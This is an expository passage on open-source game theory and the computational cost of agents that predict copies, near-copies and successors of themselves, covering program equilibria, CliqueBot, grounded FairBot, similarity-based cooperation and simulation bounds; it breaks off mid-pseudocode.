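# The computational cost of agents that model copies and successors of themselves

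## What it means for an agent to model a copy or a successor

An agent models another agent when it predicts what the other will do before acting itself. If the other agent is a copy or near-copy, it is predicting the first agent at the same time, so each agent's reasoning includes the other's. The simplest example is two computer programs that read each other's source code and then each output one of two moves, cooperate or defect.

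The moves earn points according to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with the first program's points listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each program gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Players who pick their moves separately therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

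### Two programs that never halt

Access to the other program's text seems to make the game easy. Howard describes the obvious plan: read the other program, run it to see how it responds to one's own code, and then pick the best reply. Running another agent's program to see what it outputs is simulation. A simple version of the plan just copies the other's move:

```
run the other program, with my source code as its input
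output the move that it outputs
```

The program needs only one simulation against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects, and it then makes the same move as that opponent. Suppose both players submit this program, and call the two copies A and B.

1. A needs B's move, so it runs B on A's source code.
2. The simulated B needs A's move, so it runs A on B's source code.
3. The simulated A needs B's move, so it runs B on A's source code.

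Step 3 repeats step 1 one level down, with the same program and the same input, so the computation never stops. After a thousand rounds, the computer holds a thousand unfinished runs in memory, none of which has produced a move.

Howard called this an infinite regress, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave it as their reason for turning from simulation to logic. Having a neutral computer run the simulation does not by itself end the regress. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers a computer that simulates the two agents playing each other before the real agents move. For the simulated agents to face the same situation as the real ones, they need a simulation of their own first, and so on without end.

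More computing time would not settle what A and B do. Write A(B) for A's move against B. The two programs amount to two equations, A(B) = B(A) and B(A) = A(B). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these equations, and nothing in either program favours one over the other. If B instead output the opposite of A's move, no pair of moves would satisfy the equations. A pair of moves that satisfies them is a fixed point, and Barasz and colleagues point out that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none. Rubinstein similarly objects in the 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* that the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" is not an algorithm, because it does not pick out a single action when the opponent follows it too.

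### Program games

A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and moves the players' choice back a step. Each player submits a program, each program reads the others' source code and outputs a move, and the moves earn the ordinary payoffs. If the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, and uᵢ is player i's payoff function in the ordinary game, then player i receives

uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

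A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by replacing their own program with another. The players are whoever wrote the programs, and the programs themselves need not calculate payoffs.

If two players both submit the program "if the other program's source code equals mine, cooperate; otherwise defect", each gets 2. If one of them switches to any other program, the original program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Neither program runs the other, so there is no regress. Howard calculated this program's score in a tournament with five copies of it and five copies of a program that always defects, where every entrant plays every other once. Each defector gets 1 point from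 each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recognising program gets 2 points from each of its four games against copies of itself and 1 from each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

The comparison requires a program to have its own source code. A program can't contain a complete copy of its own text, because the text would have to be longer than itself, but it can store its instructions as quoted data and rebuild the full text from them. It writes the instructions as they stand, then writes them again in quotation marks. The stored data doesn't need to contain a quoted copy of itself, because the program produces that copy as it rebuilds the text. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own source a quine. Howard's article includes a self-recognising program in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat them, and a closing line.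 Later authors mostly assume that each program has access to its own source, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) notes that quines would give all the same results.

Several researchers have described this setting. Preston McAfee did so in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered only as his own article was about to go to print. Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of players who wear their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) on their foreheads. Rubinstein presented the setting in 1998 as a game between machines. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave it its name and proved a theorem about which payoffs such equilibria can reach. Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can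 read.

Any definition of a program game needs a rule for programs that never produce an output. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always halt. Rubinstein gave each player a default action that takes effect if the machine produces no legitimate output; with defection as the default, A and B would get 1 each. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) admits only sets of programs in which every program halts against every other. Howard required an output within a fixed time or number of steps. Howard's rule is closest to how real software runs, and it makes the amount of computation part of the game, because a program with a good method may still reach the limit before it produces an output.

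### Copies, near-copies and successors

A copy is another running instance of the same program, or of the same model weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. An identical copy also has the same input and the same random bits, so it must produce the same output. A and B were identical copies because each received the same text as input, so their moves had to match if they ever made any. But neither program used that fact, which alone does not determine which move they would both make.

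A near-copy shares most but not all of the program, or has the same weights but a different input. Very small differences can matter. Howard noted that a few extra spaces in one line of his program, with the matching change in its data, produce a second program that recognises itself and defects against the first. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which one player writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules have the same logic, yet the programs defect against each other and get 1 each.

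Copies also stop being exact copies when their memories differ. Howard counted any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so two copies with different records of past games are no longer the same type. He proposed that a program check only the subroutine that the other uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate if that subroutine matches its own, even if the rest of the two programs differ a great deal.

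For language models, near-copies are the ordinary case. Oesterheld's natural example is two copies of GPT-4 playing a game against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that the programs in a program game could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Two instances of one model share every weight but may act differently under different prompts. They may also know little about each other, perhaps only that they come from the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues therefore replace the other program's source code with a belief, a probability distribution over the programs the other player might have submitted. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more precise information about the other program increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

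A successor is an agent that an earlier agent builds, or turns itself into, to act after it. A program that rewrites its own code produces one. The two agents need not wait for each other's answers, since the earlier one has usually finished by the time the later one acts. The regress instead runs forward in time, because the successor may build a successor of its own, and so on, and the first agent has to decide whether to trust the whole line. Simulating the successors is a poor way to decide, because the usual reason to build a successor is that it can do things, or will meet situations, that its builder cannot work through in advance.

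### Measures of cost

Running time is the number of elementary steps a computation takes. In a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, one step reads a symbol on a tape, writes a symbol in its place and moves to a neighbouring cell. Memory is the amount of storage the computation needs, measured in tape cells for a Turing machine. The pair A and B would exceed any finite limit on running time or memory.

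It is often more convenient to count simulations, meaning how many times one program runs another, including runs inside runs. This count does not depend on how long each program takes by itself, so a program that needs five simulations of an opponent may be quick to run or infeasible, depending on the opponent.

Proof length matters for programs that reason about each other's code in formal logic. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. If the opponent always defects and k is 10, the search fails because even this obvious fact takes more than ten characters to prove, so the program cooperates and gets 0. If k is a billion (around 200,000 pages), the search succeeds, so the program defects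 and gets 1. Even a short proof can still take a long time to find. The program goes through all possible strings in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of just two symbols gives about two billion strings of up to 30 symbols. Practical proof software uses heuristics to guide the search.

The natural unit for measuring a language model's computation is the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A model uses tokens when it reads a description of another agent, and more when it writes out its reasoning about that agent.

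Limits like these already affect how people write such programs. Filan took part in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between JavaScript programs. The tournament capped the length of each entry and disqualified programs that ran too long. Some entrants fitted fairly clever analysis within the length limit. Filan recalls that for the others, simple checks on the opponent's source code were better than nothing.

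Whether a method is usable usually depends on how fast the computation it needs grows with the size of the problem. Growth is polynomial if the amount of computation stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of that size. If ten agents each compare their code with that of every other agent, they make 10 × 9 = 90 comparisons, and n agents make n(n − 1), which is less than n². Growth is exponential if the amount multiplies with every step. If a program runs two others, and each of those runs two more, the tenth level alone has 1,024 runs, and each further level has twice as many as the one before.

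A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however much time it has. The classic example is whether a given program will ever halt. A program that is still running after 1,000 steps might halt at step 1,001 or never, and no general method can determine which. Researchers often replace such a question with an easier one. Cooper and colleagues, for instance, wanted to know whether a program's output depends on its private random bits. That is undecidable, so their method checks whether the program reads those bits.

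NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time method can solve them, although particular cases can be easy. A method is tractable if the computation it needs grows at most polynomially in the quantities that matter, such as the number of agents, the depth of reasoning, or the running time of the modeled agent.

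### Ways of handling the regress

Researchers have found several ways to avoid the endless chain or to cut it short:

- Compare code: check whether the other program is the same as one's own, and skip the simulation.
- Run the other program, but with a small chance of acting at once instead, so that the chain ends, as Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed.
- Prove something about the other program, such as that it will cooperate, within a limit on proof length.
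- Put a price on simulation, as in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), where only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so.
- Solve for a fixed point: find moves or beliefs that remain correct when every agent takes the others' into account.
- Choose one policy for all copies, instead of predicting each copy separately.
- Check a successor's design for the properties that matter, instead of simulating what it will do.

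## Limits on predicting an equally fast agent, and the shortcut for identical copies

The programs A and B never halted because each ran the other in full before making a move. A better method might work out another program's move without running it, in less time than the program itself takes. This is easy for some programs, such as one whose only instruction is "defect", but no method can do it for every program.

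### Why a predictor cannot always keep up

Suppose that every program has a limit of a million steps, and that a program with no answer by then counts as defecting. Suppose also that someone has built a predictor that reads any such program's source code and outputs the program's move, always correctly and always within 999,000 steps. Anyone could then write this program:

```
run the predictor on my own source code
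output the opposite of the move that it predicts
```

If fetching the source code and reversing the answer take fewer than 1,000 steps, the program finishes in time. It defects if the predictor outputs "cooperate" and cooperates if it outputs "defect", so the prediction is always wrong and no such predictor can exist.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used an argument of this kind in 1965 to prove that machines with more time can solve more problems, a result that computer scientists call the time hierarchy theorem. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied it to what he calls deciders, meaning anything that takes in a question and answers yes or no, from a thermostat to a person. Each decider has T steps, where T may grow with the length of the question and of the decider's own description, and Lloyd counts silence after T steps as a no. He then imagines an endless table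 with a row for every decider and a column for every question. Its top corner might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | no |

The entries on the diagonal are yes, yes, no, and reversing them gives no, no, yes. A decider that gave the reversed answers would disagree with decider 1 on question 1, with decider 2 on question 2, and so on down the table, so it can't have a row. But every decider that answers within T steps has a row, so no decider can give the reversed answers within T steps. A predictor that could fill in any entry within T steps would make such a decider possible, because reversing an answer takes almost no time, so no such predictor exists either.

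The predictor still fails even though the reversal takes a small amount of time. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, cite a standard theorem that for any Turing machine, another can do the same work faster by any constant factor, apart from the time to read the input. Speeding up the predictor this way would leave time for the reversal.

Lloyd notes that a machine can compute the reversed diagonal in roughly T² steps, so only deciders limited to T steps cannot compute it. Without a time limit, prediction becomes undecidable, because a general predictor would have to determine whether each decider ever reaches an answer.

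Lloyd also considers deciders that can take descriptions of deciders, including themselves, as input. By the same reasoning, a decider with a time limit cannot always predict its own decisions within that limit. Lloyd concludes that simulating one's own decision takes longer than making it. This result does not establish how well a particular agent, such as a language model, can predict its own answers.

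All these results concern the worst case, and particular agents can take very little computation to predict. Lloyd recalls studying the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time and then always ordering the same dish, as his wife knew he would. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) describes a program he wrote that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked. It guessed the next key correctly about 70% of the time without simulating anyone's brain, by looking up what the person had usually pressed after the same recent sequence.

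Nobody yet knows how common such shortcuts are. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture that a machine able to reproduce the output of every other machine must use some form of step-by-step simulation for most of them. The universal machines in textbooks work this way. Krumm and Müller tried several ways of making the conjecture precise but could not settle it.

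### The overhead of simulation

A predictor with no shortcut can still run the other program. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine from its description. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, a universal machine with several tapes can do this with only a logarithmic factor of slowdown. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so simulating a million steps takes about 20 million steps, times some constant.

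Nobody can reduce this overhead by much. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems can be solved in about n²(log n)² steps but not in n² steps, where n is the length of the input. A universal machine that ran faster by a factor of (log n)² cannot exist, because it would solve these problems in n² steps.

The overhead can be much larger if the predictor has a less capable machine. To check whether a string of length n reads the same in both directions, a two-tape machine needs a number of steps proportional to n, but a one-tape machine needs a number proportional to n² because its head has to travel back and forth. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, a one-tape machine can always reproduce f(n) steps of a multitape machine in about f(n)² steps at worst, so reproducing a million steps could take a trillion.

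Aaronson argues that computational limits of this kind can't stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, because Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. For example, a single program can simulate every n²-step program in n^2.0001 steps, although only for extremely long inputs, because at ordinary lengths the logarithmic overhead is larger than the factor n^0.0001. Alice must keep the prediction from Bob, who could otherwise defy it. She can still show him afterwards that she knew, by sealing the prediction in an envelope or sending it encrypted and releasing the key later.

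Alice's advantage works in only one direction, though, since she and Bob can't each have more computing power than the other.

### Two agents that predict each other

Philosophers debated this problem in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a person whose strongest wish is to prove a predictor wrong. The person has all the predictor's data and can work out what they imply before choosing. If the data imply that the person will choose option 1, the person works this out too and chooses something else. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all, even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret.

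Choosing at random also helps such a person, but less than repeating the predictor's calculation and then doing something else, which never fails if the person can finish the calculation. With n options, a random choice still matches the prediction with probability 1/n, so with two options it fails half the time.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven had assumed without argument that the predictor and the person trying to avoid prediction (the "avoider") can both finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough time to finish. But the predictor has to work out what the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to repeat what the predictor calculates, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that both can have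 enough time the Compatibility Premise, and found no reason to accept it.

Let p be the number of steps available to the predictor and a the number available to the avoider. If both sides predict by simulation and p is larger than a, the avoider runs out of time before learning the prediction, and the prediction comes true. If a is larger than p, the predictor runs out of time and can only guess. For any avoider there could be a predictor with enough time, and for any predictor an avoider with enough time, but Scriven needed one avoider that could escape every possible predictor.

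Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no time limit, who waits to choose until the calculation is complete. If the avoider can have unlimited time, so can the predictor. Each then waits for the other and neither ever stops, like A and B.

A predictor and an avoider can't both succeed by any method, because an avoider who learns the prediction makes it false. But if two programs that aim to cooperate each predict that the other will cooperate, and each cooperates as a result, both predictions are correct. Their obstacle is the time that mutual simulation takes, and a method that avoids full simulation might remove it.

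### Less memory, but far more time

A version of the diagonal argument applies to memory. If agents may use s cells of memory, a predictor can't work for all of them with much less than s. If agents are instead limited to t steps, each may use up to about t cells, but a predictor can reproduce its result with far fewer.

In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that about t/log t memory cells are enough to simulate t steps of a multitape Turing machine. This was the best result until *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced the requirement to about √(t log t) cells. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the memory needed for a trillion-step computation from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million.

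Williams's method has four main ideas:

1. Divide the computation into blocks of b steps. A tape head can move at most b cells during a block, so the result of the block depends only on the machine's state at the start and on a few stretches of tape, each about b cells long.
2. The machine last changed each of these stretches in some earlier block. The result of the final block therefore depends on the results of a few earlier blocks, which depend on a few still earlier ones, and so on. These dependencies form a tree with up to about t/b levels.
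3. Calculate each result only when it is needed, then discard it. Done in the obvious way, this keeps one result of b cells at every level, for a total of about (t/b) × b = t cells, which saves nothing.
4. Use the same b cells at every level. An algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 does this by adding new values to whatever the cells already contain and subtracting them again later. Each level then needs only about log b cells of its own.

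The total is about b + (t/b) log b cells. As b grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The total is smallest when b is about √(t log t), which gives Williams's result.

The method is extremely slow because it repeatedly recalculates the same blocks and does exponentially long arithmetic for each one. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, put the running time at 2 to a power proportional to √(t log t). For a computation of only t = 10,000 steps, √(t log t) is about 365, so if the constant of proportionality is 1, the simulation takes around 10^110 steps. An agent that is short of memory therefore can't use the method to predict another agent in a realistic amount of time.

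The saving also depends on the kind of machine. In *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, Shalunov (2025) proved the same square-root bound for circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates, with the number of gates in place of t. Williams could not extend his result to random-access machines, which, like ordinary computers, can jump to any memory cell. Henzinger and colleagues report that OpenAI has since found a simulation of these machines that needs about t^(4/5) cells, or about 4 billion for a trillion steps.

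Random choices are a further obstacle, because a simulation that recalculates a block has to use the same coin flips each time, and storing them can take as much memory as the method was supposed to save. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, used recent counting algorithms to reduce the memory needed to simulate randomised machines to about t/√(log t) cells. For a trillion steps, that is about 160 billion cells, compared with 6 million for a machine that flips no coins. The calculation also gives only the probability of each answer and can't determine how another agent's private coin flips will come out.

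### Why an identical copy needs no simulation

An agent that knows it is facing an identical copy can skip the simulation. The two must make the same move, so the agent learns the copy's move by finishing its own decision, which it had to do anyway. The diagonal argument doesn't apply here, because it requires a program that does the opposite of what the predictor outputs, and an identical copy always does the same.

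The agent still has to choose a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, a match means that either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. A program can compare these results and cooperate without predicting anything. Choosing one policy for many copies extends the same idea to larger groups.

The shortcut fails if the two agents have different inputs. Suppose two instances of the same program receive the messages "you are player 1" and "you are player 2", and the program defects when it is player 1. Player 1's move then differs from player 2's. To find out what player 2 will do, player 1 has to run the program again with player 2's message as input. If the program does this before every move, player 2 does the same for player 1, and the regress returns.

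Identical copies can also act differently if each uses its own random numbers. If a program cooperates with probability p, two copies that randomize independently make the same move with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5.

An edit can be worse than either, because a small edit can have a large effect. Changing "cooperate" to "defect" in the last line of a million-line program may reverse every move the program makes, so an agent that treated a 99.9999% match as good enough would be easy to exploit.

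### CliqueBot and exact matching

The safest policy is to use the shortcut only when the two programs match exactly. The self-recognising program from the previous section follows this policy, cooperating if the other program's source code equals its own and defecting otherwise. Cooper and colleagues, among others, call it CliqueBot.

CliqueBot's running time is linear in the length of its source code. Comparing two texts of a million characters takes at most a million comparisons, and the program can stop at the first difference. The comparison time doesn't depend on how long the opponent would run or whether it would ever halt. Comparing source code therefore takes far less computation than simulating a program that runs for much longer than its source takes to read.

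Exact matching also makes a very wide range of outcomes possible in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved this for program equilibria, and game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues state the theorem, a set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they make the best possible reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the other player's harshest move is to defect, and defecting in return earns 1.

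Some of these equilibria are quite unequal. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 2/3. Player 1 then gets 4/3 on average and player 2 gets 7/3, and both amounts are above 1. To make this an equilibrium, both players can submit one text with instructions for both roles:

```
if the other program's text differs from mine: defect
if I am player 1: cooperate
if I am player 2: cooperate with probability 2/3
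```

A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Player 1 might prefer the equilibrium in which both always cooperate, but can't reach it by changing only its own program. Because the theorem allows many equilibria, the players have to agree on one before they write their programs.

They also have to agree on the exact text, because two versions of CliqueBot that differ only in spacing or wording defect against each other, as in the examples from Howard and Oesterheld. A program could ignore spacing and variable names when comparing texts, but there would always be other ways to write the same rule.

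No program can tell in every case whether another behaves as it does, though this would be the ideal test because it wouldn't depend on how the other was written. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M and then cooperates. This second program behaves like one that simply cooperates if M halts, and never makes a move if M doesn't. A general test for equivalent behaviour would therefore determine whether M halts, which is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

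A time limit makes the equivalence of two programs decidable, because one can run both on every possible input until they answer or reach the limit. But there are 2^100, or about 10^30, inputs of 100 bits, and when the input is another program's source code, it is usually much longer than 100 bits.

### Programs that see only a similarity score

Another possibility is to give the programs less information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies games in which each program receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are. A trusted intermediary might supply the number, or the programs might be able to detect that they came from the same code base.

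In the simplest case, each program has a threshold and receives a score, which is the distance between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise drawn separately for each program. A program cooperates if its score is at or below its threshold and defects if the score is higher. In one example, the noise is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The payoffs are 3 each if both programs cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

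If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the score never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. If player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1 and both scores fall between 0.1 and 1.1. Player 1's program defects when its score is above 0.9, which happens 20% of the time. Player 2's program defects when its score is above 1, which happens 10% of the time. Each defection by player 1 gives player 1 an extra point, for an average gain of 0.2. Each defection by player 2 deprives player 1 of 3 points, for an average loss of 0.3. Player 1's average payoff therefore falls from 3 to 2.9.

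With the previous section's payoffs, where mutual cooperation earns 2, the gain and the loss are both 0.2. Two thresholds of 1 are still an equilibrium, but only just. The players are also in equilibrium if they both choose the same threshold anywhere else between 0 and 1, or if their thresholds are so low that both programs always defect.

The shape of the noise also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the noise follows a bell curve and the payoffs are the same as in the previous section, the players' common threshold can't be above the peak of the curve. Half of all scores between two matching programs lie above the peak, so each program cooperates at most half the time.

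A score can support as wide a range of outcomes as full access to source code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem in which the score is 0 if the other player submitted exactly the expected program and 1 otherwise. This is the same comparison CliqueBot makes, but whoever supplies the score carries it out.

Less artificial scores narrow the range. Suppose the game treats both players alike, each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff regardless of the other's move, and no program looks more similar to a given program than an exact copy does. Then, with some further conditions on the score, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. Otherwise, the player getting less could submit a copy of the other player's program. Under such a score, the unequal split of 4/3 and 7/3 could not be one of these equilibria.

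A single number is also much easier for a neural network to handle than another network's weights, since a network that reads a second network of its own size needs an input at least as large as itself. An intermediary still has to calculate the score, which Oesterheld and colleagues defined in their experiments as the average difference between the two networks' outputs on the same random inputs, plus noise. The inputs include a made-up similarity score, so neither network has to wait for the other and there is no regress. If the intermediary estimates the average from 1,000 samples, it runs each network 1,000 times, however deeply either network might otherwise have reasoned about the other.

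The experiments used a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each move is a function, and a network cooperates more the closer its function is to a target. Each network gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The researchers trained two networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, the two ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

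In another 28 runs, each network first trained against exact copies of itself and against random networks, and so learned to cooperate at low scores and defect at high ones. When the two networks then trained against each other, 26 of the runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection. The two networks' payoffs usually differed very little.

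The networks cooperated almost fully after the practice stage, but cooperated less once they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that distinguishing copies from random networks is easier than distinguishing a cooperative opponent from one that has learned to exploit others. A network that has learned only the easier task may cooperate with opponents that are not similar enough to cooperate in return.

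## Programs that run each other, and when the simulations end

A program that runs its opponent finds out what the opponent does, however the other player wrote it, so the differences in spacing and wording that defeat CliqueBot stop mattering. The programs A and B used this method and never halted. Grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld proposed, differs from them by one line:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
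otherwise: run the other program on my source code and output its move
```

The grounding probability ε is a small number such as 0.05.

### The length of the chain

If both players submit grounded FairBot, player 1's program usually runs player 2's, which usually runs player 1's again, and so on until one of the runs cooperates without looking any further. Let L be the average number of runs in this chain, counting the real program as the first. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same average length. Therefore

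L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε.

At ε = 0.05 the chain has 20 runs on average, the real one and 19 simulations. Player 2's program starts its own chain, so the whole game takes about 40 runs. Only 0.6% of chains (0.95^100) have more than 100 runs, and the probability that a chain never ends is zero.

The last run in the chain cooperates, the run above it copies that move, and so on up to the real program. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate with each other.

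This is also an equilibrium. With the payoffs from Howard's table, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose player 1 switches to a program that cooperates with probability p when it faces grounded FairBot. Player 2's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and player 1 gets, on average,

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, player 1's payoff is highest at p = 1, where it is 2, the same as before the switch. A program that always defects gets 1.1 at ε = 0.05. Player 1 can't do better with a program that cooperates in simulations and defects in reality, because the program receives the same input in both cases.

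A larger ε makes the chain shorter. With these payoffs, ε could be as high as 1/2, which gives an average of two runs. In a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player only 1.1, the same calculation requires ε to be at most 1/11, so the chain averages at least 11 runs. A small ε also limits the loss against a program that always defects, since grounded FairBot loses a point to that program whenever it cooperates without simulating it.

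Most runs in a long chain only pass the same move upwards. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that this was wasteful, since a search for a proof of cooperation takes no longer when ε is smaller. Oesterheld agreed, but pointed out that a clever compiler could avoid most of the work. If it recognised both programs as grounded FairBots, it could draw the length of the chain at random instead of running the chain. It could also work out that every link copies a cooperative move, and output "cooperate" immediately. But this shortcut requires recognising the opponent's code, which ordinary simulation does not.

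### What one simulation can and cannot reveal

Grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld showed how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way. The program makes the strategy's opening move with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would respond to the opponent's last move. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can outscore it.

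The construction works only for strategies that react to a single previous move by the opponent. It can't reproduce grim trigger, for example, which cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then always defects. Grim trigger depends on the whole history, so it requires more than one simulation.

Grounded FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. To exploit such an opponent safely, it would have to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if it defected, which again takes more than one simulation. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld questioned whether this exploitation is always desirable. The other player may have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates, a second that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the first, and further programs in the same series. Defecting against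 the first program then means losing the cooperation of the second.

A program can avoid the recursion by running its opponent against a simple third program instead of against itself, but an opponent can exploit this. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that runs the opponent against an unconditional cooperator and cooperates if the opponent does. Against grounded FairBot, this takes at most two nested runs. But an opponent can read the source code of whatever it faces, and the post includes a short program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators and defects against every other program. To learn how the opponent will treat it, a program has to give the opponent its own source code, which brings back the recursion.

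### The blow-up with three players

With three players, the obvious extension of grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs both opponents, cooperating only if both do. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, so the runs form a tree instead of a chain. At ε = 0.05, each level of the tree has on average 1.9 times as many runs as the one before, and the tenth level has about 613 (1.9^10).

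Let q be the probability that such a program ever halts. It can act at once, with probability ε, or it can start two runs that both halt, with probability (1 − ε)q². So

q = ε + (1 − ε)q².

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = ε/(1 − ε). To see which one is right for a small ε, Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability that the program halts within a given number of levels of simulation. At ε = 0.05, the program halts without any simulation 5% of the time. Allowing one level raises the figure to 5.24% and allowing two raises it to 5.26%, but adding more levels never raises it above ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/19. For any ε below 1/2, the program halts with probability ε/(1 − ε), and when ε is small, nearly all of these halts occur because the program acted without running any simulations. The game has a result only if all three real programs halt. If they use separate random numbers,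 the chance of that at ε = 0.05 is (1/19)³, or about 1 in 6,900.

A higher ε would stop the growth. At ε = 0.6 each run starts 0.8 new ones on average, and the whole tree averages 5 runs. But the programs then ignore their opponents 60% of the time, so a defector often escapes punishment. More players make this worse, since with ten the average number of runs is finite only if ε is above 8/9.

Another solution is to simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, so that the simulations again form a chain, with an average length of 1/ε. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives everyone 1 point, including themselves, or keeps 2. Each program copies the move of the opponent it simulates. If player 1 always defects, the other two each defect with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 90% at ε = 0.05. Player 1 then gains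 1 point by defecting but loses about 1.8 because the others defect. Cooperation remains an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3.

It works because defecting punishes everyone, so no program has to identify who defected first. Cooper and colleagues also describe a game where this is essential. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or keep 8. Player 1 can punish one of them by moving 3 points from that player to the other. Suppose player 1's program simulates only player 2's program, which defects. Player 2's program may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a simulation that it ran itself. If player 1 then punishes player 2, player 3 gets 3 extra points for having defected. Player 1's program therefore needs both opponents' moves, in the right order.

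### A shared random sequence

The tree grows out of control because each run decides separately whether to stop. Cooper and colleagues coordinate these decisions by treating random numbers as part of a program's input. A program that runs another can then choose which random numbers the other receives. Their program works like this, in simplified form:

```
input: the other programs, and a shared sequence r0, r1, r2, ... of random numbers from 0 to 1
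T = the position of the first number below ε
for t = 1 to T:
    for each player j, including me:
        record the move of program j, run on the sequence from r(T+1−t) onwards
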